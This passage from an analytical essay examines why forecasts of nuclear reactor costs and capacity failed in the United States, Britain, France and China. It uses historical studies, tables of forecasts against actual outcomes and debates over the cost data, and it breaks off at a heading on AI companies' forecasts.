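A 1980 study that IFP cites estimates that regulation raised plant costs by 176%, to about 2.8 times their earlier level, between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. In Falk's record, real costs rose by a factor of 3.8 between plants begun in 1966–67 and those begun in 1974–75, so by this estimate regulation accounts for most of the increase. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade group, estimated that changes during the 1970s roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per kilowatt and tripled the design work. The Forum had an interest in blaming regulators, but Komanoff, then a critic of the industry, quoted its figures to support his own account.

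Lang reports that the cost of coal plants less than doubled after 1968, while the cost of American reactors begun between 1968 and 1978 rose about sevenfold. Higher wages and general environmental rules affected both, so as a rough estimate, something specific to nuclear power multiplied reactor costs by at least 3.5. Safety rules are the obvious candidate, but reactors are also harder to build, and poor management would have cost more on a nuclear site.

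There is good evidence that management mattered. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a study for Congress, found the regulatory process more unpredictable than necessary and the changes to existing reactors very costly. But it also reported that several utilities had recently kept to their budgets and schedules under the same procedures. In *Beyond Vogtle* (2026), Komanoff, who now supports building reactors, and James Boucher similarly blame the cost of the recent Vogtle project on the utility's incompetence.

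Local politics affected costs too. In *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, Cohen (1979) found that public participation in licensing had a major effect on the costs of plants licensed between 1967 and 1978. She attributed this effect to regulators' inability to resolve certain issues. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that pro-environmental attitudes and policies were associated with higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants, though it calls the evidence only suggestive.

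Regulation probably accounts for more than half of the real increase in costs up to the mid-1970s, but that share includes costs that better managers would have avoided. A new rule adds the most cost at a site with an unfinished design and badly coordinated crews, so the increase cannot be divided into separate shares for regulation and management.

### Could forecasters have expected it?

Pielke argues in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the rise in American costs was not inevitable and reflected policy choices. Even if he is right, a forecaster in 1970 had to predict which policies the government would choose. Devanney could be right that many of the safety rules were wasteful, but the utilities would still have been wrong to leave them out of their forecasts.

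Nobody in 1966 could have predicted the individual events. Congress had not yet passed the law behind the Calvert Cliffs ruling, and no engineer could have named the year in which a reactor would melt down. But nearly all the changes raised costs, so forecasters needed to raise their central estimate as well as widen the range around it. A forecaster who treated the events as outside shocks would only have widened the range, which would have been an improvement but not enough.

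If growth in the industry leads to stricter rules, a forecaster who assumes a hundred new reactors cannot estimate their cost from the savings of experience alone. The new reactors will also bring more incidents, scrutiny and rules, which raise the cost and reduce later orders. Komanoff's 1981 regression accounted for this by including the size of the whole industry, and his forecasts were much more accurate than the government's.

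Forecasters could have predicted stricter safety rules before they could have predicted how large the change would be. In 1966 a careful forecaster could have noticed that reactors were becoming larger and more numerous, and that the Bodega Bay proposal had exposed a hazard the designs had not accounted for. This was reason to expect stricter rules, but not enough to put a number on the change. By the end of 1971, after the cooling tests and the Calvert Cliffs ruling, it was clear that new rules would apply to unfinished plants. Statistical studies of actual costs began to appear in 1974.

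Even a forecaster who extrapolated the rise in costs would have needed a realistic construction time to predict what a plant would cost. From the early 1970s, real costs rose by about 14% a year. Plants that opened around 1974 cost about $1,280 per kilowatt in Falk's 2006 dollars. Utilities expected their next plants to take 68 months to build. Extending the trend over that period gives about $2,700 per kilowatt, twice the utilities' own forecast but little more than half of the $4,817 they eventually paid. Construction actually took 132 months, and extending the trend over that period gives about $5,400.

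## Forecasts of nuclear capacity and electricity demand

Utilities forecast what a single plant would cost. Government agencies forecast how much nuclear capacity the country would build, because plans for uranium mines, fuel factories and research depended on the total. They measured capacity in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, about the capacity of one large reactor.

### Forecasts for 1980

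In its 1962 report to President Kennedy, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) expected 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* (Goodman and Krymm, 1975), an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists the later American forecasts.

| Year of forecast | Forecast for 1980 (gigawatts) | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | 0.8 |
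| 1964 | 75 | 1.4 |
| 1966 | 95 | 1.8 |
| 1967 | 145 | 2.8 |
| 1970 | 150 | 2.9 |
| 1971 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 1972 | 132 | 2.5 |
| 1974 | 102 | 2.0 |
| Actual | about 52 | |

The United States had 49.7 gigawatts of nuclear capacity at the start of 1979, according to *Nuclear Power Development* (Krymm and Charpentier, 1980). Few reactors opened in the next two years, so the total for 1980 was about 52 gigawatts.

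The oldest forecast was the closest, and the only one that was too low. Its accuracy was partly luck, because most of the reactors running in 1980 came from the rush of orders after 1965, when utilities believed that reactors would cost far less than they did. If the utilities had known the true cost, they would probably have ordered fewer, and even the forecast of 40 gigawatts might have been too high.

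The AEC raised its forecasts as orders came in. Resources reported at the end of 1967 that the top of each range tended to become the bottom of the next. The range was 60 to 90 gigawatts in 1964, 80 to 110 in 1966 and 120 to 170 in 1967. Goodman and Krymm suggest that better designs and the successful operation of several stations might explain the increases. But the biggest increase came in May 1967, before any large American reactor had reached full power. By that October, utilities had less than 3 gigawatts running and 58 in total, including all announced plants. To reach 150 gigawatts by 1980, they would have had to order 92 more within a few years. The AEC was extrapolating a boom that had begun with fixed prices, which the manufacturers no longer offered.

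### Forecasts for 2000

The forecasts for the end of the century were much further off.

| Forecast | Capacity in 2000 (gigawatts) | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1972 | 825–1,500 | 8–15 |
| AEC, 1974 | 850–1,400 | 9–14 |
| AEC's successor, 1975 | 625–1,250 | 6–13 |
| AEC's successor, by 1977 | 380–620 | 4–6 |
| Government expectation, early 1979 | 340 | 3.5 |
| Actual | 98 | |

The AEC's forecasting branch produced the 1972 figures, which *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett) cites as an example of exaggerated projections. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over the AEC's research in 1975, cut the lowest forecast from 850 gigawatts to 625 and then to 380, according to *Expansion Potential for Existing Nuclear Power Station Sites* (Cope and Bauman, 1977).

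None of these ranges included the actual figure. Even a forecast that assumed a ban on new projects was too high. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, estimated that nuclear capacity would reach 152 gigawatts by the early 1990s if regulators issued no more construction permits and utilities finished every plant that already had one. Regulators did not impose a ban, but utilities abandoned many of the plants that had permits.

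The AEC's February 1974 forecast included a "Case B" of 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Energy Center Site Survey-1975* (1976). The figure may be older, since it is also close to the middle of the AEC's 1972 range. People often quote it and credit it to the Energy Information Administration, as Marvel and May do in *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, but Congress created that agency only in 1977, when the government's highest forecast had already fallen to about 620 gigawatts.

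In Case B, the AEC assumed that electricity would stay cheap compared with other fuels and that a reactor would take about five and a half years to build and start up. Plants begun in 1974 and 1975 took eleven years. According to Marvel and May, the forecasters expected capacity to grow by almost 700 gigawatts in the 1990s alone. To meet that forecast, utilities would have had to open more than one large reactor a week for ten years.

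Much lower figures were also in print. In 1974, a Ford Foundation project on energy policy published scenarios in which Americans used energy more efficiently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission converted these scenarios into capacity, and two of them had 49 and 180 gigawatts of nuclear power in 2000, one below the actual figure and one above it. The project was exploring policies and did not offer the scenarios as predictions. But anyone who doubted that electricity use would keep growing at the old rate could have used them to make a much more accurate forecast than the AEC's.

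*Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, compared forecasts of how much heat reactors would produce for power generation. Westinghouse's forecast was the highest, at about twelve times the actual amount.

### Forecasts for the world

The IAEA, whose tasks include promoting nuclear power, made similar forecasts for the whole world. Its central forecast from 1975, by Goodman and Krymm, was 3,600 gigawatts by 2000, up from 92 that year, with a maximum of 5,300. In December 1974, the AEC had forecast 2,450 to 3,950. By 1980, Krymm and Charpentier were forecasting 1,030 to 1,650. The world had about 350 gigawatts in 2000, a tenth of the IAEA's 1975 forecast.

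The American and international figures were not independent. For the richer countries, Goodman and Krymm relied on estimates by groups of national experts. For the Soviet Union, about which they had little information, they partly extrapolated the past relationship between its nuclear programme and the American one. An error in the American forecast could therefore carry over into the Soviet one.

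They also described the obstacles well, discussing finance, safety, licensing and public opposition, and they noted that past nuclear forecasts had depended on "the optimism of the forecaster" and the date. Yet their central forecast required nuclear capacity to grow by almost 16% a year for 25 years, and they did not estimate how much each obstacle would reduce capacity.

### The ten-year doubling

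Nuclear forecasts usually started from a forecast of all electricity use. A companion study, Lane's *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (1977), describes the steps. The forecaster estimated future electricity use, converted it into the capacity needed, subtracted the existing stations that would still be running, and decided how much of the remainder would be nuclear. In symbols,

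N = N₀ + s × (T − T₀)

where N is future nuclear capacity, N₀ the nuclear capacity already running, T the total capacity the country will need, T₀ the total it already has, and s the nuclear share of new plants. This version leaves out the replacement of old stations.

Estimating T seemed the safest step. American electricity production had doubled in almost every decade since 1900, or grown about 7% a year. Goodman and Krymm recalled a "firm belief" that growth of 7% to 8% would continue in industrial countries for at least the rest of the century. Forecasters could find support for this belief in each other's work. Lane noted that most methods extrapolated past trends in some way, and that when forecasters averaged experts' opinions, those experts had presumably extrapolated too.

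A small error in the growth rate compounds into a large one over 28 years. If electricity use had grown by 7% a year, it would have reached 6.6 times its 1972 level by 2000 (1.07^28). It actually grew by about 2.8% a year, reaching 2.2 times its 1972 level (1.028^28).

The United States had 398 gigawatts of generating capacity of all kinds at the end of 1972. If that total had grown in line with electricity use, the figures for 2000 would compare as follows, using 1,200 gigawatts as the middle of the AEC's 1972 range.

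| | At 7% growth, with the AEC's forecast | At 2.8% growth, with actual nuclear capacity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity (gigawatts) | 2,650 | 860 | 3.1 times |
| Nuclear share of the total | 45% | 11% | 4.0 times |
| Nuclear capacity (gigawatts) | 1,200 | 98 | 12 times |

On this calculation, demand explains a factor of about three and nuclear power's share explains a factor of four. But this understates the effect of demand, because utilities rarely replace a working coal station with a reactor. Nuclear power was competing mainly for new capacity, which slower growth reduced far more than total capacity.

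The AEC's forecast implied that utilities would add about 2,250 gigawatts of new capacity and that 53% of it would be nuclear. At the actual growth rate of demand, they needed only about 465 gigawatts. If 53% of that had been nuclear, the country would have had about 260 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, including the 15 already running in 1972. Slower demand growth therefore accounts for the drop from 1,200 to 260 gigawatts, a factor of 4.6. The remaining drop from 260 to 98, a factor of 2.7, comes from utilities choosing reactors less often than the AEC expected.

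Both calculations assume that electricity demand grows 7% a year throughout. If the AEC expected growth to slow before 2000, less of its error came from overestimating demand and more from overestimating nuclear power's share. Either way, even with a perfect forecast of electricity use, the AEC's figure would have been between 2.7 and 4 times too high.

Forecasters corrected their estimates of electricity demand sooner than their estimates of nuclear power's share. In early 1976 Lane expected the United States to generate 6,200 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000, about 1.6 times the actual total of roughly 3,800 billion. He expected reactors to supply two thirds of that electricity, but they supplied only a fifth of the actual total.

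### Why growth slowed after 1973

The price of crude oil quadrupled in less than three months in the winter of 1973–74, and many people expected this to help nuclear power. Goodman and Krymm calculated that fuel for a reactor would cost at most $4 per megawatt-hour, against $16 for an oil-fired station. At a capacity factor of 65%, that would save about $70 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, enough to recover the extra construction cost within three or four years. They thought that, on economic grounds alone, nearly all new stations meant to run around the clock in large networks should be nuclear from 1980.

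But expensive energy also gave people a reason to use less electricity. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1984 study of nuclear power, reports that electricity demand grew 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. After falling in real terms for twenty years, electricity prices rose by about 4% a year above inflation from 1970 to 1982. If each 1% increase in price cuts electricity use by, say, 0.5%, the price rise alone would take two percentage points off yearly growth.

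The economy also grew more slowly and needed less additional electricity for each unit of growth. In the 1960s electricity use had grown about twice as fast as national output, but in the 1970s the two grew at about the same rate. The causes overlap, because some of this change came from households and factories wasting less electricity in response to higher prices.

High construction costs also reduced demand, because customers paid for the new plants through their electricity bills and so had a reason to use less. Underestimating the cost of reactors therefore contributed to overestimating how many the country would need. A forecaster who combined separate departments' estimates of construction costs and demand would have missed this connection.

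### How utilities responded

Most utilities in the early 1970s forecast demand by extending its past trend, ignoring national output and price. This had worked well enough for decades because they could plan and build a power station in four years or less. If a utility expects demand to grow 7% a year and it grows 2.6%, the forecast is 18% too high after four years and 52% too high after ten. By the mid-1970s a reactor took about ten years from plan to operation, so utilities had to forecast much further ahead. They have to do so again now when they plan for data centres.

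Utilities revised their forecasts slowly. The Office of Technology Assessment found that utilities' forecasts of generating capacity peaked in 1972. That year they overestimated construction in the second half of the 1970s by 25% and in the first half of the 1980s by 60%. They lowered their forecasts of peak demand every year from 1974, but not by enough. In the summer of 1982 the United States had 580 gigawatts of capacity of all kinds, about 75 gigawatts less than utilities had forecast five years earlier.

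Their caution was understandable at first. In 1974 and 1975 the country was in a deep recession just after an oil embargo, and a trend that had lasted seventy years might well have resumed. A utility that built too little also risked blackouts. But many utilities kept treating slow growth as an anomaly while they finished plants they had begun earlier. Their spare capacity above peak demand rose from about 21% in 1973, peaked at about 37%, and was still 33% in 1982.

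Utilities' cutbacks fell most heavily on nuclear projects. By 1983, American utilities had cancelled about 110 of the 246 gigawatts of reactors they had ever ordered. They cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units, because reactors took longer to build and their real cost had risen faster. Slower growth in demand therefore also reduced nuclear power's share of the remaining plants.

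Krymm and Charpentier thought the fall in reactor orders in the late 1970s could not be explained "in economic terms" and blamed human and political factors. They argued that reactors produced cheaper power than oil and, in most industrial countries, coal. Even if they were right about costs, a utility with a third more capacity than it needed had a good economic reason not to order another plant of any kind.

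### The case for breeder reactors

Ordinary reactors release less than 1% of the energy that uranium could in principle provide. A breeder reactor turns much of the remaining uranium into plutonium, which it can use as fuel. Breeders would be most valuable if the world built so many ordinary reactors that cheap uranium ran out.

Goodman and Krymm calculated that the reactors in their central forecast would almost exhaust the known reserves of low-cost uranium by 1990. Their figures for 2000 included 856 gigawatts of breeders outside the communist countries, more than twice the actual capacity of all the world's reactors that year. In 1971 President Nixon had called for a commercial demonstration breeder by 1980, saying that breeders could extend the uranium supply "from decades to centuries".

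Uranium scarcity would make breeders worth building only if it raised the price of uranium a great deal. Goodman and Krymm also estimated that ore at five times the usual price would raise the cost of nuclear electricity by no more than 50%, so uranium made up at most an eighth of the cost. If construction accounts for two thirds, as in Falk's figures, a breeder that needed no mined uranium could cost at most 19% more to build than an ordinary reactor and still break even. With uranium at five times the usual price, it could cost up to 94% more.

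The AEC published a cost-benefit study of its breeder programme in 1969 and later updated it. The study compared the cost of supplying the country's electricity over several decades with and without breeders, and it concluded that the savings would far exceed the cost of the research. In outline, the saving in any year is

saving = electricity from breeders × (cost per megawatt-hour from other plants − cost from breeders)

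The demand forecast affects this result in two ways. If electricity use grows quickly, utilities need more breeders, and they also use up cheap uranium sooner, which makes ordinary reactors more expensive to run. An error in the demand forecast therefore changes the estimated saving more than proportionally.

The result also depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future money. A billion dollars saved 30 years from now is worth $131 million today at 7% and $57 million at 10%. The government had to pay for breeder research decades before most of the benefits would arrive.

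The cost of breeders was the most uncertain input, since nobody had built a commercial one. *Economic Strategy for Developing Nuclear Breeder Reactors*, a 1968 working paper from MIT's business school by an economist outside the AEC, dealt with this by using design studies that four manufacturers, including General Electric and Westinghouse, had prepared in 1964. It estimated future breeder sales from utilities' purchases of ordinary reactors, using data available in 1967. Those purchases included the underpriced turnkey plants. The paper acknowledged that selling prices might differ from costs and described its results as "no more than a first impression".

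The physicist Thomas Cochran challenged the AEC's study in his 1974 book *The Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor*. He argued that the AEC had overestimated electricity demand and underestimated both the supply of uranium and the cost of building breeders. With assumptions he considered more realistic, the programme was not worth its cost.

Cochran was clearly right about demand, and the forecasts of a uranium shortage soon changed too. Krymm had helped calculate that cheap uranium reserves would be nearly gone by 1990, but by 1980 he and Charpentier were writing that known and probable resources would amply cover even the largest nuclear programmes until 2000. Higher prices had encouraged companies to look for more ore, and the IAEA had cut its forecast of world nuclear capacity by more than half. Krymm and Charpentier still supported breeders, but now as a longer-term source of fuel. In 1983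 Congress stopped funding the American demonstration breeder at Clinch River, Tennessee, before construction of the reactor had begun.

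## Nuclear forecasts in Britain, France and China

American reactors became more expensive while their designs, safety rules, builders and owners were all changing, so it is impossible to tell from American figures alone which change mattered most. In Britain, France and China, the state made most of the decisions, and a few state-owned companies bought the reactors, whereas dozens of utilities bought them in America. If the number of buyers had been the main American problem, all three countries should have forecast their costs well. France mostly did, China seems to have kept its costs steady, and Britain forecast its costs badly.

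### Britain chooses its own reactor

In February 1955 the British government published a plan for twelve nuclear stations with a total capacity of 1,500 to 2,000 megawatts by 1965. It expected their electricity to cost about as much as coal power, after deducting the value of the plutonium they would produce. The first British power reactor, Calder Hall, opened the next year on time and within budget, as Kelsey recounts in *When Missions Fail* (2023), a study of British technology policy. In 1957, after the Suez crisis had interrupted oil supplies, the government tripled its target. Coal and oil then became cheaper, the government slowed the programme, and the last station opened in 1971. As in America, the early capacity forecast was about right, but the one made after a wave of enthusiasm was much too high.

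In 1965 the British government chose a new British design, the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), for a second programme of 8,000 megawatts. The choice rested largely on the bids for one station, Dungeness B. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state utility that would own the station, assessed the bids with the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that had designed the AGR. They found the AGR cheaper than an American boiling-water reactor. Dungeness B was due to open in 1970, but its builders finished it in 1983, at more than twice the forecast cost after adjusting for inflation. Three groups of companies built the first five AGR stations, each using its own version of the design, and no other country bought an AGR.

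The economist David Henderson, who had worked in the Treasury and the Ministry of Aviation, estimated the damage in a 1977 paper, "Two British Errors". The other error was Concorde, the supersonic airliner. He used cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's costs and benefits to the whole country, and put the combined loss at £4.4 billion in 1975 prices. That was at least twelve times what British universities were spending on research and development. The total depends on an assumption about what the country would otherwise have done with the money, so it is less certain than the delay at Dungeness B.

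Henderson blamed two habits of government. State engineers who favoured the projects monopolised the advice that reached ministers. By convention, officials also did not comment on other departments' business and gave advice anonymously, so nobody was personally responsible for being wrong.

Kelsey checked this account against government files and found much of it right. Alec Cairncross, the head of the Government Economic Service, suspected that the assessment of Dungeness B was biased. Treasury officials wondered how the AGR had become competitive so quickly but thought they lacked the expertise to object. The Ministry of Power's scientific advisers could not check the comparison with American reactors because the Generating Board refused to give them the figures. Other ministry officials feared that the design of the pressure vessel, which encloses the reactor, was essentially unfinished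 and that changes could sharply raise the cost. Kelsey thinks the Treasury would have objected more loudly if it had known this.

But better information might not have changed the decision. Ministers wanted to export the AGR, which would have been hard if they had doubted it themselves. In 1966 James Callaghan, the finance minister, overruled his own officials because of the "risk of damage to export prospects". Kelsey also disputes Henderson's claim that the government learned nothing, since it cut back both programmes in the 1970s.

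### France builds to plan for demand that never came

France started with gas-cooled reactors of its own design, then switched around 1970 to an American design, which it built under licence from Westinghouse. Électricité de France (EDF), the state utility, ordered the reactors in large batches and managed their construction itself. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler 2009) is the main source on the results. By 2000 France had 58 reactors of the American design, which supplied almost 80% of its electricity. They took 76 months to build on average, compared with 108 months for a sample of American reactors.

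The demand forecasts behind the programme were much worse. They came from a commission called PEON, in which officials, nuclear researchers and EDF planned the country's reactors. In 1973 it forecast that France would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), but actual use was about 430. *Nuclear Power: the great illusion*, a critical study by the French association Global Chance, lists the commission's successive forecasts, including those for 1985.

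| Year of forecast | Forecast for 1985 (terawatt-hours) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 410 | +35% |
| 1968, 1970 and 1973 | 400 | +32% |
| 1974 | 355–420 | +17% to +39% |
| 1976 | 365 | +20% |
| 1978 | 350–450 | +16% to +49% |
| 1979 | 400–450 | +32% to +49% |
| Actual | 303 | |

The commission began by assuming, as the Americans had, that electricity demand would double every ten years. Its 1976 forecast was more accurate, but it then raised its forecast again, so its estimate six years ahead was no better than the one it had made 21 years ahead. In its last reports it still expected 158 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, including about 40 gigawatts from breeder reactors. France ended up with about 63 gigawatts and no commercial breeders.

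American utilities responded to slow demand by cancelling reactors, but Global Chance reports that EDF did not cancel any orders. Instead, it looked for ways to use the surplus electricity. According to Grubler, France exported about 77 terawatt-hours a year, a fifth of its nuclear output, and builders put electric heating into two thirds of new homes. EDF also reduced its reactors' output when demand was low. Over their lifetimes, the reactors ran at about 77% of capacity, against 86.5% in Switzerland. This lower rate raises the construction cost of each megawatt-hour by 12%. In the early 1980s, EDF's debt was nearly twice its annual sales.

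A forecasting error is harder to notice when a reactor is finished before it is needed than when it is cancelled. France's record of building reactors to plan therefore shows that it could build them, but is little evidence that the plan was good.

### How fast French costs rose

For decades EDF and the government did not publish what the reactors had cost, so in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) Grubler worked it out from total construction spending each year. He assumed that spending on each reactor rose to a peak midway through construction and then fell, and divided each year's total by the capacity that builders had in effect completed that year. He estimated that the cost per kilowatt, in 1998 francs, rose from about 4,200 in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990. The last four reactors cost about 14,500 francs per kilowatt, some 3.5 times as much as the early ones.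 He called this a case of negative learning.

In 2012 the Cour des Comptes, France's national audit office, published construction costs for pairs of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) compared these costs with Grubler's estimates in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*. The two sets of figures agreed for the early reactors, but Grubler's estimates were too high for the late ones. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque calculated that costs rose by 3.76% a year on the auditors' figures and 8.97% on Grubler's. This comparison overstates the difference, because Grubler himself put the rise at 5% to 6% a year up to 1990.

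Koomey and colleagues, who include Grubler, object that the audited total of €73 billion leaves out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs*, met much of this objection by adding engineering costs supplied by EDF. On their figures, the overnight cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of 2.4, from €920 for two reactors finished in 1980 to €2,200 for two finished in 2000, in 2010 euros. This is probably the best estimate available. In their American data, the most expensive reactor cost 14 times as much as the cheapest.

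The increase did not come evenly. It came mostly when EDF changed designs, and construction times followed the same pattern.

| Series | Reactors | Size (megawatts) | Average construction time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 126 |

EDF's managers had understood the value of leaving a design alone. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the company in the 1970s, recalled that engineers who proposed improvements were told to save them for the next series, but "right now, we change nothing". Later series used larger reactors and more French parts. The state's nuclear research agency had pushed for an entirely French design, which became the N4. Grubler attributes most of the cost increase to these choices and little of it to safety. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that reactors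 with better safety records cost more, so safety probably had some effect.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell with experience of the same type of reactor, though not with experience in general. Their evidence is thin because they had only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, experience and construction time all rose together. An ordinary regression found no significant effects, so they got their result by combining the correlated variables into a few composite ones. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel added American data and found the same pattern: experience lowered costs only when the same firm built the same model again. They put the saving on the second unit at 12.4%, but they estimate that 1% more experience cuts cost by 0.124%, which compounds to only about 8% when experience doubles. That saving is far smaller than the 20% or more that nuclear forecasters once borrowed from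 other industries.

EDF's cost forecasts were fairly good. In 1976 it expected a reactor in 1985 to cost less than 6,500 francs per kilowatt. In 1978 it raised this to about 7,800, and Grubler puts the actual cost at 7,833. The forecasts lagged a few years behind rising costs, but the errors were much smaller than a factor of three. EDF kept them secret and used them for its own planning, so it had no outside audience to persuade. The published official forecasts were slower to adjust. For the N4 reactors, forecasters expected savings that never came, and in the 1990s the official figures still did not show the overruns that insiders must have known about. Since Grubler overestimated the cost of the late reactors, the N4 forecasts may have been somewhat less wrong than he thought.

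France's next design did much worse. EDF started building the first French EPR, a 1,600-megawatt reactor, at Flamanville in 2007, after a long gap in orders. By the end of 2012 the reactor's estimated cost had risen from about €3 billion to €8.5 billion, and it did not supply power until December 2024. EDF had also been the buyer in the 1970s, but now the design was new and many of the people who knew how to build reactors had retired.

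### The argument over seven countries

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, the source of Lang's data, covers 58% of all reactors built worldwide. Lovering and her co-authors concluded that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive. They treat the United States as an outlier, and their best counterexample is South Korea, where costs fell steadily. South Korea imported large foreign reactors instead of starting with small demonstration plants, and a single company designs, builds, owns and runs its plants.

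Critics objected to the choice of data. Koomey and colleagues point out that South Korea is the only one of the seven countries whose costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures are unaudited and come from the utility itself. A chart comparing nuclear with solar power left out West Germany, Canada and India, where nuclear costs had risen. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues note in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* that the number of South Korean reactors varies between 24 and 28 in the paper they criticize, although only 24 existed in 2014. Some of the recorded costs may therefore be the utility's estimates for unfinished plants, which would repeat O'Connor's mistake of mixing forecasts with results.

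Koomey's group also complained that outsiders couldn't check the data, but the Breakthrough Institute, where two of the paper's three authors worked, has since put them online. In *Apples and oranges* (2017), Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied that their critics had confused the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs. The distinction is fair, because costs can rise for decades while forecasters keep up with them, as EDF nearly did, or stay flat while every project goes over budget.

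The gap between forecast and actual cost matters more for judging forecasts, and the critics have better data on it. Gilbert and colleagues report on 180 reactors in seven countries, a slightly different group that includes Britain and Switzerland but not South Korea. More than 97% of the reactors cost more than forecast. Half overran by more than 65%, and a quarter by more than 179%. Only 47 of the 180 were outside the United States and France, so the sample is weaker evidence about the rest of the world than the number of countries suggests. But it doesn't support the idea that overruns were mainly an American problem.

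### China's steady costs

Neither group covered China, which has built more reactors than any other country over the past two decades. In *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (*Nature*, July 2025), Liu, He and colleagues used cost data they had collected on Chinese plants. The overnight cost per kilowatt had halved by the early 2000s and has stayed roughly level since. Most Chinese reactors take five to six years to build.

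Their main explanation is that China gradually replaced imported equipment and foreign contractors with its own. Until 2005 Chinese firms did the civil engineering and made the simpler parts. Between 2005 and 2010 they moved on to safety-critical parts, such as reactor cores, while the country built about 30 reactors of two domestic models. Some Chinese components, including tubes and pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. They also credit stable rules, cheap state loans and guaranteed electricity prices.

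This is a different process from learning by doing. Liu, the lead author, said in a talk at Harvard, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, that he had found little sign that experience made Chinese reactors cheaper. He found no significant learning effect on costs for one of the two domestic models. The other became cheaper, but its builders were also buying more Chinese parts and putting up to six units on one site. Construction firms got faster at the concrete and steel structure as they gained experience, while installation firms got slower, probably because the equipment kept changing. If this is right, much of the saving came from replacing expensive suppliers with cheaper ones, which a country can do only once.

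The data need some caution. Liu had no audited accounts and relied on news stories, industry reports, statistical yearbooks and environmental assessments, which companies file before construction and again before operation. He tried to use final costs, but an early filing would give only the planned budget. He removed interest by assuming a rate of 3.5%, and assumed that twin reactors cost the same. The companies themselves report the share of Chinese parts, and they treat a high share as an achievement. Gilbert and colleagues mention wider concerns about the reliability of information on China's programme.

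Construction times are much easier to verify, and they support the general picture, since a project in serious trouble rarely finishes in six years. The main exceptions are the first plants of a new design, whether Chinese or foreign. At Taishan, where China built the same type of reactor as at Flamanville, the cost rose from about 50 billion yuan to 85 billion, an overrun of 70%. In September 2025 Wang Binghua, a former head of one of the state nuclear companies, called the construction cost of newer designs "a very serious and urgent issue", according to GMT8 Press.

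China's experience may also be hard to copy. Liu estimates that the country's own newer design costs about $2,000 per kilowatt at home and twice that in Pakistan, the only country that has bought it.

### Conditions that went with accurate forecasts

Having one dominant buyer was not enough. Britain's Generating Board bought five of the country's seven AGR stations and still chose a reactor whose design was unfinished. Its dominance may have made matters worse, because England and Wales had no rival buyer whose results could be compared with its own. A single buyer helped in France because EDF had thousands of engineers, managed the building sites itself and for a time refused to change the design.

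The evidence is strongest for repeating a design, because countries sometimes repeated designs and sometimes changed them while the buyer stayed the same. EDF took about the same time to build each of its 34 900-megawatt reactors, then almost twice as long to build reactors of the new N4 design. China built most reactors of its domestic models quickly but had trouble with the first plants of new designs, such as Taishan.

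France's safety rules changed little during construction, yet its costs more than doubled, so changing rules cannot fully explain rising costs. But the French increase took about 20 years, whereas American costs nearly quadrupled in eight. Larger and newer designs probably raised costs in both countries, and unstable rules and inexperienced owners probably raised them considerably further in the United States.

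The effect of trained suppliers is the hardest to isolate. In their main building programmes, France, South Korea and China all drew on tested foreign designs and built up their own industries while orders were steady, so they had practised suppliers, repeated designs and a committed buyer at the same time. Skills seem to fade when orders stop, as at Flamanville, but that reactor's design was also new.

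American utilities in effect assumed that their next reactor would cost about what recent ones had. This works if the same people build a copy of the last reactor under the same rules. EDF's forecasts also followed recent costs, but they were close to the actual costs because less changed before its reactors were finished than in the United States.

In all four countries, forecasters went wrong when they estimated the cost of a new design as if builders already had experience with it. Greenacre and Heptonstall (2012), in *Cost Methodologies Project*, reviewed about 75 studies and found that forecasters kept expecting costs to fall, even after raising their starting point. Forecasts made before 2005 showed costs falling to about £1,500 per kilowatt by 2010. Later forecasts put the 2010 cost above £3,500 but still showed it falling afterwards. In 2012 the British government assumed that nuclear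 electricity would cost about £67 per megawatt-hour by 2023, down from about £97. A year later it agreed to pay £92.50 per megawatt-hour for power from the next British plant, Hinkley Point C, which was still under construction in 2023.

Official capacity plans were also too high in all four countries, though by very different amounts. China planned to have 58 gigawatts running by 2020 and had about 50. Its electricity use kept growing fast, so it avoided overestimating demand, the error that left France with a surplus and American utilities with cancelled plants.

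## AI companies' forecasts of prices, sales and electricity use

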